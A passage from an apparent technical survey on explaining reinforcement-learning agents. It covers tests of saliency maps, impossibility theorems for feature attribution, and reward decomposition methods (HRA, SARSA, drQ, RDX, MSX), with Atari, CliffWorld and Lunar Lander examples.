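However, the ranking depended on the covering. With random noise instead of black, SARFA's advantage score in Ms. Pac-Man was −0.74, worse than the −0.22 of a random map. These SARFA maps were made using black circles as the perturbation. With blurred circles, the score rose to 1.12 on the noise test but fell from 1.70 to 0.23 on the black test. Changing the sliding block from black to grey produced the same pattern. RISE came closest to doing reasonably well on every version of the test, but it was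 well behind the best method on each.

A map can also score well on this test by uncovering pixels in an order that produces strange screens the agent overrates. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by the agent's Q-value for the complete screen, so every curve ends at 1. An area of 5.65 in Frostbite therefore means that the agent gave partly covered screens several times the Q-value of the complete screen.

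Huber and colleagues conclude that no method identifies the most relevant region in general, and that researchers should first decide what they want to know. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, SARFA with black circles shows which objects' presence mattered for the choice of action. None of the SARFA maps they looked at for that game marked the displayed score, while maps from the other methods often did. They consider this sensible because the score shows how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move. An agent might still use it, as the experiments on Amidar showed.

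### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some methods cannot reliably show how an output depends on a feature, however carefully people read the scores. The theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores φⱼ add up to the difference between the output for the input x and the average output for a baseline, such as an all-black screen:

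Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline

Suppose the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. A method is linear if it always gives each feature in such a sum the score it would get if its function were the whole output. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a common version of Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose an agent's only input is the height of a ball, which is now 10, and the baseline is a height of 0. Agent A's Q-value equals the height. Agent B's Q-value rises by 3 per unit up to a height of 5, then falls by 1 per unit. Both Q-values are 0 at the baseline and 10 now, so any complete method gives the height a score of 10 for both agents. But raising the ball to 11 would increase A's Q-value to 11 and reduce B's to 9.

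The main theorem shows that this problem is general. Choose any behaviour for the output as one feature varies within a range around its current value, and choose any score. Some model has both that behaviour and that score. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't tell whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same. In the language of statistical tests,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

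A test's sensitivity is its chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and its specificity is its chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Each refers to the model on which the test does worst. If a test detects every real dependence at least 90% of the time, then for some model without the dependence it is right at most 10% of the time. Random guessing achieves the same trade-off.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave as chosen inside the range and follow a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

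The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might all behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME often did better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a feature, while people usually interpret saliency maps in terms of whole objects. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring features in groups.

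Gradients correctly show the effect of a small enough change, and SHAP and integrated gradients are reliable if the model is linear. For larger changes, one can simply make the change and look at the output. Suppose the output changes at most L times as fast as the feature, the range has length δ, and a change of ε is worth detecting. With n random trials, Bilodeau and colleagues show that a simple test never raises a false alarm and has

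sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. Altering the game, as Blüml and colleagues did with the opponent's paddle, applies the same principle to a few changes chosen because someone suspects they matter.

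### Attention trajectories

Beylier and colleagues offer the fullest reply to these criticisms. They track how much saliency each object in a game receives over the course of training, and call this the agent's attention, although their agents have no attention layer. Five safeguards are meant to make the results more reliable than readings of individual maps:

- They replace visual impressions with a number for each object.
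- They compare groups of agents on the same frames, so that a quirk of the saliency method, such as favouring large objects, should affect both groups.
- They check differences in attention against differences in behaviour.
- They follow each agent through training on a fixed set of 50 frames. Any change must then come from the weights, and an edge detector would show none.
- They repeat the main comparisons with other saliency methods.

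The number for an object o is

h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

The calculation uses relevance propagation twice. The first pass gives Rₖ(x), the relevance of neuron k in the network's last hidden layer to the output for frame x. The researchers keep the neurons that together hold at least 90% of the relevance. The second pass starts from each of these neurons with a relevance of 1, and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the part that reaches the pixels of object o. If two neurons have relevances of 4 and 1, and pass 0.5 and 0.2 of their relevance to the ball, the ball's relevance for that frame is 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2. The final step averages each object's relevance over the frames in X.

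Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods, while DQN and its variant QR-DQN learn Q-values. In Breakout, all the agents first shifted their attention from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. Later, the share of attention on the bricks rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO. Game scores do not explain this difference, since QR-DQN scored about 400, like A2C and PPO, while DQN reached only about 200.

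Changing the colour of the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents lose nearly all their score at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and a wall, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The attention profiles had correctly indicated which agents would fail.

They also found that the replay buffer was a partial cause. DQN and QR-DQN learn from this store of past moves, which can repeat rare arrangements of bricks many times. Enlarging the buffer increased attention to the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

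In all four games, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar profiles than agents trained with different algorithms. Separation between the algorithms ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation).

Researchers trained 50 A2C agents on each of three versions of Pong. The first version had one ball, the second added a ball that earned no reward, and the third rewarded the agent for hitting the added ball. Agents in the second version attended mainly to the original ball, and those in the third mainly to the added one. The separation between these two groups was 0.97. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. Agents in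 the second version still sometimes played the worthless ball, as expected from their remaining attention to it.

Beylier and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards, but their appendix shows that the ball's physics also differed. The added ball bounced off the opponent's paddle in the second version and passed through it in the third. This weakens the evidence that reward alone caused the difference, but it doesn't affect the match between attention and behaviour.

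The last experiments used PPO agents that controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles. The agents received camera images and proprioception, the body's sense of its own position and movement. In one task, the arm used a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Attention to proprioception rose while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, and attention to vision rose once the reward depended on parking the car.

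In the other task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. Agents attended more to proprioception than to vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved and the arm could learn their positions by feel. The researchers trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random, and these agents attended significantly more to the buttons (p = 0.009). However, they had hardly learned the task, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the agents with fixed buttons, so the difference in attention might reflect poor performance. Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would test more directly whether they rely on fixed positions.

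The table shows how well each result held up.

| Result | Other saliency methods | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN attend more to bricks | Held with all three others | Confirmed by recolouring the bricks |
| Profiles differ between algorithms | Held in Breakout and Space Invaders | Tested only in Breakout |
| Rewards affect which ball gets attention | Held with all three others, less sharply | Confirmed by the agents' choice of ball |
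| Arm agents shift towards vision | Not repeated | Coincided with rising task success |
| Moving buttons get more attention | Same direction with gradients, but inconclusive | No direct test |

The other three methods were gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and blurring. Their results agreed on the main comparisons but not on the amounts. In the Pong experiments, they placed more than 60% of their saliency on the background, far more than relevance propagation did. Doubling the size of the ball also raised its share of attention, even before training. A figure such as 60% for the bricks is therefore useful for comparing agents under one method, but it doesn't mean the bricks account for 60% of a decision.

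The profile also requires someone to list the objects in advance, and it has no entry for relations such as distances.

### A console with known workings

None of these tests compares a map with a trained network's true mechanism, because nobody knows that mechanism. Planted cues, such as the hint pixels of Greydanus and colleagues, supply only one known fact about an agent. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose testing explanation methods on the Atari console itself, which is complex but fully documented. They took the idea from Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor and found that the tools did not recover how it worked.

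An ordinary emulator of the console has no useful gradients, because its program consists of discrete steps. Maier and colleagues wrote two new emulators that provide them. For example, the program often jumps to another instruction if a certain bit is 1. The emulator makes the jump exactly as the console would, but calculates the gradient as if the bit could vary smoothly between 0 and 1:

value = soft + stop(hard − soft)

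Here "hard" is the exact result and "soft" is the smooth one. The two soft terms cancel when the program runs, leaving the exact result. The stop function excludes everything inside its brackets from the gradient calculation, so only the smooth version contributes to the gradient. On all 64 games tested, both emulators exactly reproduced the memory and screen of a reference emulator.

In a first demonstration, the researchers examined how the joystick affects the screen in Space Invaders. Pushing it right moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient was zero everywhere because it could not pass through the cannon's position, which is a whole number. A gradient map would therefore have wrongly shown that the joystick had no effect. After the researchers added a smooth approximation at that point, the entire gradient fell on the cannon, with equal and opposite values for right and left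 and zero for up and down. They knew where the plain gradient failed and what the right answer was, which nobody would know for a trained network.

Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked any explanation methods or studied a trained agent. The emulators provide a known answer about how the joystick and the game's program produce the picture, but not about how an agent's network uses that picture. Two agents could receive identical Pong screens while one follows the ball and the other follows the opponent's paddle, and the console's workings would be the same for both.

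## How does reward decomposition explain why one action was preferred?

Even a saliency map that passed every test would not show what the agent expected to gain from its choice. An ordinary Q-value gives only one number per action. If a car's Q-value is 8 for swerving and 5 for braking, a passenger can tell that the car preferred swerving by 3, but not whether that difference came from safety, speed or comfort. Reward decomposition can show this because it gives each kind of reward its own Q-value.

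Designers often already have the information needed to decompose a reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that played the video game Dota 2, whose reward was the sum of more than ten types of reward, including kills, deaths and net worth.

### Component Q-values

To decompose the reward, the designer lists a set C of reward types, and the environment returns one number for each type at every step. The total reward is still their sum:

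R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

The component Q-value Q_c(s, a) is a Q-value that counts only rewards of type c:

Q_c(s, a) = E[R_c(s₀, a₀) + γR_c(s₁, a₁) + γ²R_c(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here s₀ = s, a₀ = a, and the agent's policy π chooses all the later actions. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so the components add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Suppose swerving saves the car time worth 4 now and brings a 10% risk, one step later, of a collision that costs 20. With γ = 0.9, the time component is 4 and the collision component is 0.9 × 0.1 × (−20) = −1.8, so the Q-value is 2.2. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. (The split is by kind of reward. Splitting a Q-value by when the rewards arrive is a separate technique.)

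The sum of the component values is correct only if all the components use the same discount factor and describe the same policy. If the time component described driving at full speed and the collision component described staying parked, each value could be correct for its own policy, but no car could achieve their sum.

*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) uses a related version that separates the amount of each kind of reward from its weight. It estimates how much of each tactical feature will follow from a player's action, multiplies each amount by a weight, and adds up the results. An analyst can then change the weights and see how the ranking of actions changes. However, the estimated amounts still describe play under the old policy, and a team trained with the new weights might play differently.

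### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers originally split rewards to make learning easier. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from several subagents, each with its own reward function. Every subagent sends its Q-values for the possible actions to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total Q-value. In some tasks, a subagent can ignore much of the state, which makes its learning problem smaller.

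*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) took reward decomposition much further. In Ms. Pac-Man, its HRA agent had a separate reward and separate Q-values for every pellet, fruit and ghost. It learned close to 1,800 value functions and scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. HRA received object positions instead of raw pixels, but this alone doesn't explain the gain, since an A3C agent with similar input scored only 2,423. HRA also used other built-in knowledge of the game.

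*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of split to explain an agent's choices. The agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning can strike and end the game. It has nine reward types, one for each of the eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one state, the ordinary Q-values favoured moving right but didn't show which fruit the agent was after or whether it was avoiding lightning. The component Q-values gave a separate forecast for each reward type.

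Juozapaitis and colleagues then compared three ways of learning the components and found that a method can choose actions well enough in some games but still produce components that are misleading as explanations.

### Three update rules

All three methods learn from the same kind of experience. The agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c of each type, and arrives in state s′. Each component estimate Q_c(s, a) then moves part of the way towards

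r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

The methods differ only in the next action a′ they plug into this formula. HRA picks a′ separately for each component, as the action with the highest Q_c(s′, a′). Decomposed SARSA uses the action the agent takes next, which is sometimes random because the agent is still exploring. Decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ, uses the same action for every component, the one with the highest total Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′).

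Suppose the agent can go left or right in s′. The food component is 6 for left and 3 for right, and the danger component is −5 for left and −1 for right. The totals are 1 for left and 2 for right, so the agent's best action is to go right. The table shows the value of s′ that each method would use, before discounting. The SARSA row is an average for an agent that picks one move in ten at random.

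| Method | Next action a′ | Food | Danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | Best for that component alone | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Decomposed SARSA | Whatever the agent does next | 3.15 | −1.2 | 1.95 |
| drQ | Best for the total | 3 | −1 | 2 |

### Why HRA's components describe no single policy

HRA's total of 5 combines the food from going left with the safety from going right. The agent can't go both ways, so its best total is 2. In general, the sum of the components' separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of their sum, and larger whenever the components favour different actions.

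The 2017 paper on HRA states that the summed components differ from the true optimal Q-values and that acting on them is generally not optimal. This was a deliberate compromise to get values that a network could learn quickly and that would still produce good play.

The compromise can fail badly. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that can stay where it is, collect one reward or collect another. Collecting either reward ends the game. If both rewards are 1 and γ = 0.9, the HRA values are

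- 1 for collecting either reward, and
- 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for staying, because each component assumes that the agent will collect its own reward on the next step.

The agent therefore stays. On the next step the values are the same, so it stays again and never receives any reward. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor.

Laroche and colleagues saw the same thing in a small maze game with 75 possible fruit locations and two ghosts. With γ = 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because delaying a reward by even one step reduces its value so much that waiting is unattractive. In the example above, staying would be worth only 0.8. But a low discount factor also makes the agent nearly ignore distant rewards, and its play became unstable when they added noise to the rewards.

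Separately trained components can be made consistent by training them all on the assumption that the agent will act at random after its next move. They then add up to the Q-value of a random player. The Ms. Pac-Man agent of van Seijen and colleagues used such values, and they worked well for choosing moves. They are less useful as explanations because they predict what would happen to a player who moved at random. Laroche and colleagues give the example of an agent using these values that would avoid crossing a bridge because a random walker might well fall off.

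### Gold that the agent never collects

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested all three update rules on CliffWorld, a small grid with cliffs (−10), a monster (−20 in the paper's text, −2 in a caption), gold (+10) and two treasures (+1 and +15). An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best policy follows a line of cliffs to the larger treasure and avoids the monster.

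The grid is small enough to calculate the true component Q-values of any policy exactly. At intervals during training, the researchers compared the component Q-values the agent had learned with the true ones for its current policy. The errors of drQ and decomposed SARSA fell almost to zero, and both learned the best policy. HRA's errors stayed large, and it never learned the task.

In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent should have moved up, but it kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. The component Q-values explain this mistake, because the treasure component was similar for all four actions, while the gold component was higher for the three that did not end the episode.

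Moving up collects the treasure, worth 15, and ends the episode. Bumping into the wall delays the treasure by one step, so the treasure component falls only to 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. The gold component is calculated as if the agent will use its remaining time to fetch gold. If that component were 9, hitting the wall would be worth 14.85 + 9 = 23.85. The agent never fetches the gold, because one step later hitting the wall again has the higher value.

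Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that HRA's explanations can mislead because its values do not reflect its actual policy. This is true if someone reads the components as a forecast of the rewards the agent will collect. But the agent chose its action by adding up these components, so they correctly show that the inflated gold component caused it to hit the wall. A viewer who doesn't know which update rule the agent used could easily mistake an accurate explanation of the decision for an accurate forecast.

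### Why SARSA's components describe the exploring agent

Decomposed SARSA avoids this inconsistency because every component uses the same next action. Russell and Zimdars recommended it for that reason, and Erwig and colleagues adopted it. Its components converge to the correct values for the policy that the agent follows during training, including its random moves. People usually switch off the random moves after training, so the components no longer match the policy that the agent follows.

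Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, found this problem in an agent they built to study how people understand explanations. In their strategy game, the agent must attack one of four objects at each decision and loses points for damaging friendly ones. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly object unless it had no alternative. Yet its components for friendly damage were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, which the researchers called "paranoia". The agent had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and SARSA had included the penalties for such future attacks in its value estimates.

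The distortion isn't always large. In CliffWorld, SARSA's components ended up almost as accurate as drQ's. Exploring less isn't an easy way to remove the distortion, because an explanation compares the chosen action with a rejected one, and the agent has to try rejected actions often enough during training to learn what follows from them.

### What the drQ theorem guarantees

With drQ, the agent can explore any amount during training while the components learn about the policy it would follow if it did not explore. Laroche and colleagues had already proposed this rule under the name "empathic" planning. They proved that choosing actions by the components' total value is optimal if every component has access to the full state.

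A correct total is not enough for an explanation, however. Components of 10 and −7 have the same total as components of 4 and −1, but they tell quite different stories about the risk the agent accepted. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore proved a stronger result: with probability 1, every component Q_c(s, a) converges to its true value under the optimal policy. The conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning. The agent must store its values in a table, try every action in every state without limit, and reduce the learning rate α at a suitable pace:

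Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞

For example, αₜ = 1/t meets both conditions. The updates remain large enough in total to correct any initial error, but become small enough for random variation to die out.

The usual proofs that Q-learning converges rely on each update shrinking the error on average. This doesn't hold for an individual drQ component early in training. A better estimate of danger can change which action has the highest total value, which makes the food component's target jump even though the food hasn't changed. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the error does shrink on average after a finite number of updates. By then, the total is accurate enough to identify the best action reliably, so every component is learning the value of one fixed policy.

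This argument assumes a single optimal policy. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where one route earns 10 from gold, and the other earns 12 from treasure but loses 2 to damage. Both routes total 10, but the gold component at the fork is 10 if the agent takes the first route and 0 if it takes the second, so the components have no unique correct values.

The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks. The network version of drQ works like DQN, with one output per action for each reward type, and it adds up the components to pick the next action. Its success in CliffWorld is weak evidence that it works on larger problems, because the networks there were linear and their input only marked the agent's cell. Such a network is in effect a table, which the theorem already covers.

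### Comparing two actions

Once an agent has learned its components, a person can draw them as reward bars, with one bar for each kind of reward. Comparing two sets of bars by eye is awkward when there are many of them, so Erwig and colleagues subtract one set from the other. The result is a reward difference explanation, or RDX. For a preferred action a₁ and an alternative a₂, it contains one number for each reward type:

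Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive number is a reason for a₁, and a negative number is a reason against it. The numbers add up to the difference between the two Q-values, so the explanation includes everything that entered the comparison.

The reasons for preferring an action depend on the alternative. In the fruit game, the agent preferred moving right to moving up because the advantages of moving right for three fruits totaled 0.22, while its disadvantages across four reward types totaled 0.20. When the alternative was moving left, an advantage of 0.14 for a single fruit outweighed all the disadvantages, which totaled about 0.12.

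Both Q-values are calculated on the assumption that the agent goes back to its policy right after the action, so an RDX for braking compares braking once with swerving once, not a cautious driver with a reckless one.

### The shortest sufficient list of reasons

An agent with ten reward types has an RDX with ten bars, many of them tiny. A minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, keeps only the bars needed to explain why one action was preferred. Khan, Poupart and Black introduced a similar idea in 2009 for planning problems with a known model of the environment. Their version had to show that the best action beat every alternative at once, which usually takes more reasons. Erwig and colleagues defined an MSX for a pair of actions using only positive reasons, and Juozapaitis and colleagues added a matching set of negative ones.

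The calculation starts with the total disadvantage of a₁, which is the combined size of all the negative differences:

d = Σ |Δ_c| over all c with Δ_c < 0

The positive set, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of reasons whose sum exceeds d:

MSX⁺ = the smallest M with Σ_{c in M} Δ_c > d

To find it, one adds positive differences in order of size, largest first, until the sum is greater than d. The next quantity is the just-insufficient advantage, which is what remains of the positive set without its smallest member:

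v = Σ_{c in MSX⁺} Δ_c − min_{c in MSX⁺} Δ_c

The negative set, MSX⁻, is the smallest set of disadvantages whose combined size exceeds v:

MSX⁻ = the smallest M with Σ_{c in M} (−Δ_c) > v

Suppose a car has six reward types and prefers swerving to braking, with the differences below.

| Reward type | Difference | In the MSX? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | +6 | Yes, positive set |
| Saving time | +3 | Yes, positive set |
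| Saving fuel | +1 | No |
| Comfort | −5 | Yes, negative set |
| Keeping in lane | −1.5 | Yes, negative set |
| Tyre wear | −0.5 | No |

The disadvantages add up to d = 5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 7. Avoiding collisions contributes 6, which is less than d, but adding the 3 for time gives 9, so the positive set is {6, 3}. Without the 3, the advantage would be v = 6. Comfort alone, at 5, is less than this, but adding lane-keeping gives 6.5, so the negative set is {5, 1.5}.

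The car swerved because it predicted fewer collisions and a faster journey, and these gains outweighed all the disadvantages combined. Both gains were necessary, because the loss of comfort and the departure from the lane would together have outweighed either gain alone. Fuel and tyre wear did not affect this explanation.

The MSX shows which action is preferred and why, but not how strongly. The car's full preference for swerving is 10 − 7 = 3, while the four reasons in the MSX add up to 2.5. The list can also change abruptly. If the collision advantage rose from 6 to 7.1, it would outweigh all the disadvantages by itself, and the MSX would no longer include saving time, even though saving time contributed as much as before.

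If a₁ is better or equal in every respect, it has no disadvantages to outweigh, and Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty. Explaining a close decision may require every reason, and the MSX is then no shorter than the RDX. If several sets of the same size qualify, the method selects the one with the largest sum and breaks any remaining ties by a fixed ordering.

How much the MSX shortens explanations depends on the task. When Erwig and colleagues computed it for all pairs of actions in the fruit game, one positive reason out of a possible eight was enough in the vast majority of cases. The fixed positions of the fruits make this likely, since a step towards one fruit often changes little else. A task in which every action affects every kind of reward would probably need more reasons.

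### A choice in Gopher

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, by Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer protects carrots from a gopher that tunnels up through the ground. The agent receives a reward of 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one state, it preferred moving left (LEFT) to moving left while swinging its shovel (LEFTFIRE).

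| Component | LEFT | LEFTFIRE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.882 | 0.486 | +0.396 |
| Ground | 0.683 | 0.730 | −0.047 |
| Total | 1.565 | 1.216 | +0.349 |

The agent expected moving left without swinging to earn slightly less reward from filling holes but much more from hitting the gopher. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) contains one positive reason, the gopher component, and one negative reason, the ground component.

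Lu and colleagues also suggest that the agent was getting into position to earn a double reward by hitting the gopher and filling the hole with one swing. The next state did bring a reward of 0.95, the sum of the two rewards (0.8 + 0.15). But the bars don't show that the agent chose LEFT for a double reward, because the ground component slightly favoured LEFTFIRE. They show only that the agent expected more gopher reward from LEFT, not how it would earn that reward. A plan of several moves is one possible explanation among others.

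The figures are also less direct than those in CliffWorld, because this agent received only the total reward and had to learn how to split it into the two kinds. Its estimates were fairly close, at 0.827 and 0.199 for rewards of 0.8 and 0.15 in the next state.

### Finding faults in a lunar lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues also applied the explanations to Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires one of three engines, or none, to land a craft safely. They split the reward into eight types. Four come from the task: a penalty of 100 for crashing, a bonus of 100 for landing, and the fuel costs of the main and side engines. The other four are shaping rewards, which designers add to guide an agent while it learns. These depend on the craft's angle, speed and distance from the landing pad, and on whether its legs touch the ground.

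The drQ and SARSA agents learned to land consistently. When the agent fired the main engine close to the pad, the MSX consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, although the researchers had expected the danger of crashing to dominate. They found the same pattern at most other decisions and concluded that the shaping rewards governed the agent's behaviour and that the rewards people cared about had hardly any influence.

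This is useful to a designer, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. An RDX compares single actions, and a competent agent can usually correct one mistimed burn on the next step. The crash component would then be nearly the same for both actions, even if the crash penalty strongly influenced the agent's overall policy. Retraining the agent without the shaping rewards, or without the crash penalty, would test the claim directly.

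The HRA agent never learned to land, and either flew out of the frame or toppled over and hit the ground. In one state shortly before a crash, it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine, and the RDX showed that this avoided expected penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. A crash ends the episode, so these penalties stop accumulating. Juozapaitis and colleagues blame training the components separately. Presumably the crash component underestimated the danger, since its estimates could always be computed as if later actions would save the craft.

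The components exposed a further fault, unrelated to the agent's goals. Some reward types in Lunar Lander, such as the penalty for speed, can only be negative, so their Q-values should never be above zero. The HRA agent had nevertheless learned large positive values for some of them. The researchers traced these to Adam, the standard algorithm they used to adjust the network's weights, which had produced small positive values early in training. Later updates used those values as targets, and the error grew. An ordinary Q-value would probably have hidden the mistake, because it combines bonuses and penalties and could plausibly be positive or negative.

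## What does reward decomposition leave out, and how has it been extended?

Reward bars can only show the kinds of reward that the designer chose to separate. The HRA agent for Ms. Pac-Man had a component for every pellet, fruit and ghost, while Lu and colleagues used only three for the same game, one each for dots, energy pills and ghosts. If an agent trained with these three turned left to catch a ghost, its bars would show that it expected ghost reward but not which ghost it was after. The finer split would show this, but a chart with so many bars would be very hard to read.

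Reward decomposition also needs a reward that comes in parts. Lu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (2023) that most robot tasks give one reward for success and nothing for failure. If a robot earns 1 for putting a cup on a shelf and 0 otherwise, dropping the cup and running out of time both earn 0, and the reward has no parts to separate. A designer could add rewards for gripping and lifting, but the robot might then learn to behave differently.

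### Wrong predictions and hidden cues

Even with a sensible split, the bars show what the agent predicts, which may be wrong. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Lunar Lander. The agent landed well, but after touchdown its predicted landing bonus stayed flat when it should have risen as the bonus got closer. The simulator waits many steps before giving the bonus, and nothing the agent observes changes during the wait, so its predictions could not reflect how much time had passed. Adding an input that counts the time since the craft stopped moving made the predictions much better.

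The bars also don't show which input produced a prediction. Lu and colleagues used GradCAM, a gradient method applied to a layer inside the network, to make a saliency map of the ground component's Q-value in Gopher, just after the farmer had filled a hole. The map highlighted the scoreboard. They call this a causal fallacy, because the score changes as a result of the reward. But the network may have relied on the displayed score, as the Amidar agent did. Changing the score and recording the Q-values would show whether the network relied on it, while the reward bar would look the same in both cases.

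For the same reason, reward bars can't show that an agent relies on a cue that merely accompanies reward. Suppose the CoinRun agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end had a separate reward component for the coin. This component would favour running right, both for an agent that looks for the coin and for one that only heads for the end of the level. If somebody moved the coin, the second agent might run past it while its coin bar still favoured going right. Splitting the reward more finely wouldn't help, because both agents earned the same rewards in training.

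### When the agent expects its rewards

A Q-value also combines rewards that arrive at different times. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. The discount factor is 0.95.

| Steps from now | Down: reward | Down: discounted | Up: reward | Up: discounted |
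|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 4 | 3.26 |
| Sum | 4 | 3.52 | 4 | 3.26 |

The discounted columns add up to the two Q-values, 3.52 and 3.26. Ordinary reward bars would show that one route leads to coins and the other to treasure, but not that the drone prefers the coins only because it gets most of them sooner.

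Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), trains the network to output the discounted columns. For each action, the network predicts the reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything after that. Training uses the predictions for the next state, much as Q-learning does. With N = 4, the network should predict 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0 for a drone that has flown one step down. The update multiplies these by 0.95 to get 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and 0. It then moves each number one place later, adds the last two together, and puts the reward just received (0) at the front. The result is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, which is the "Down" column of the table.

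Each prediction needs its own error signal. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum of the predictions, the individual predictions did not converge to the right values, presumably because many different sets of predictions have the same sum.

For Atari, they trained a new network with the extra outputs on an existing DQN agent's stored experience and taught it to imitate that agent's choices. The new agents outscored the originals in Breakout (399 to 387), Space Invaders (1,444 to 1,324) and Ms. Pac-Man (2,756 to 2,433). However, the forecasts describe the new agent, which may not choose for the same reasons as the original. The forecasts' totals came close to the original Q-values, but the timing of the expected rewards could still differ.

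Forecasting 40 steps ahead, the Space Invaders agent predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps, and the Breakout agent predicted one about every 15. Because positive rewards are clipped to 1 and these games have no negative rewards, each forecast is the agent's estimated probability of scoring at that step. In the Space Invaders example, the forecast showed the next two rewards as sharp peaks but spread the fourth over steps 30 to 40.

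Towers and colleagues also made a separate saliency map for each forecast. In one Breakout frame, the map for the next step was strongest on the ball, and the map for 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. A map of the whole Q-value would have mixed the two. These maps are still gradient-based, so they need the same checks as any other gradient-based map.

Forecasts for two actions can show whether a choice has lasting effects. In a Seaquest example, firing brought an expected reward soon, doing nothing brought a similar reward a little later, and after that the forecasts agreed. The agent would probably have fired a moment later anyway. (A later experiment tested whether such forecasts help people recognise an agent's goal.)

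### Forecasts of events

Rewards are not the only outcomes worth forecasting. Saulières counts 16 works that explain an action by the states it is expected to lead to, and 10 that explain it by expected rewards. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, describe a method that can forecast either rewards or events at each future step. If every kind of event has a fixed reward, the probabilities also give the expected reward:

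expected reward at step h = Σ_k r_k × (probability of event k at step h)

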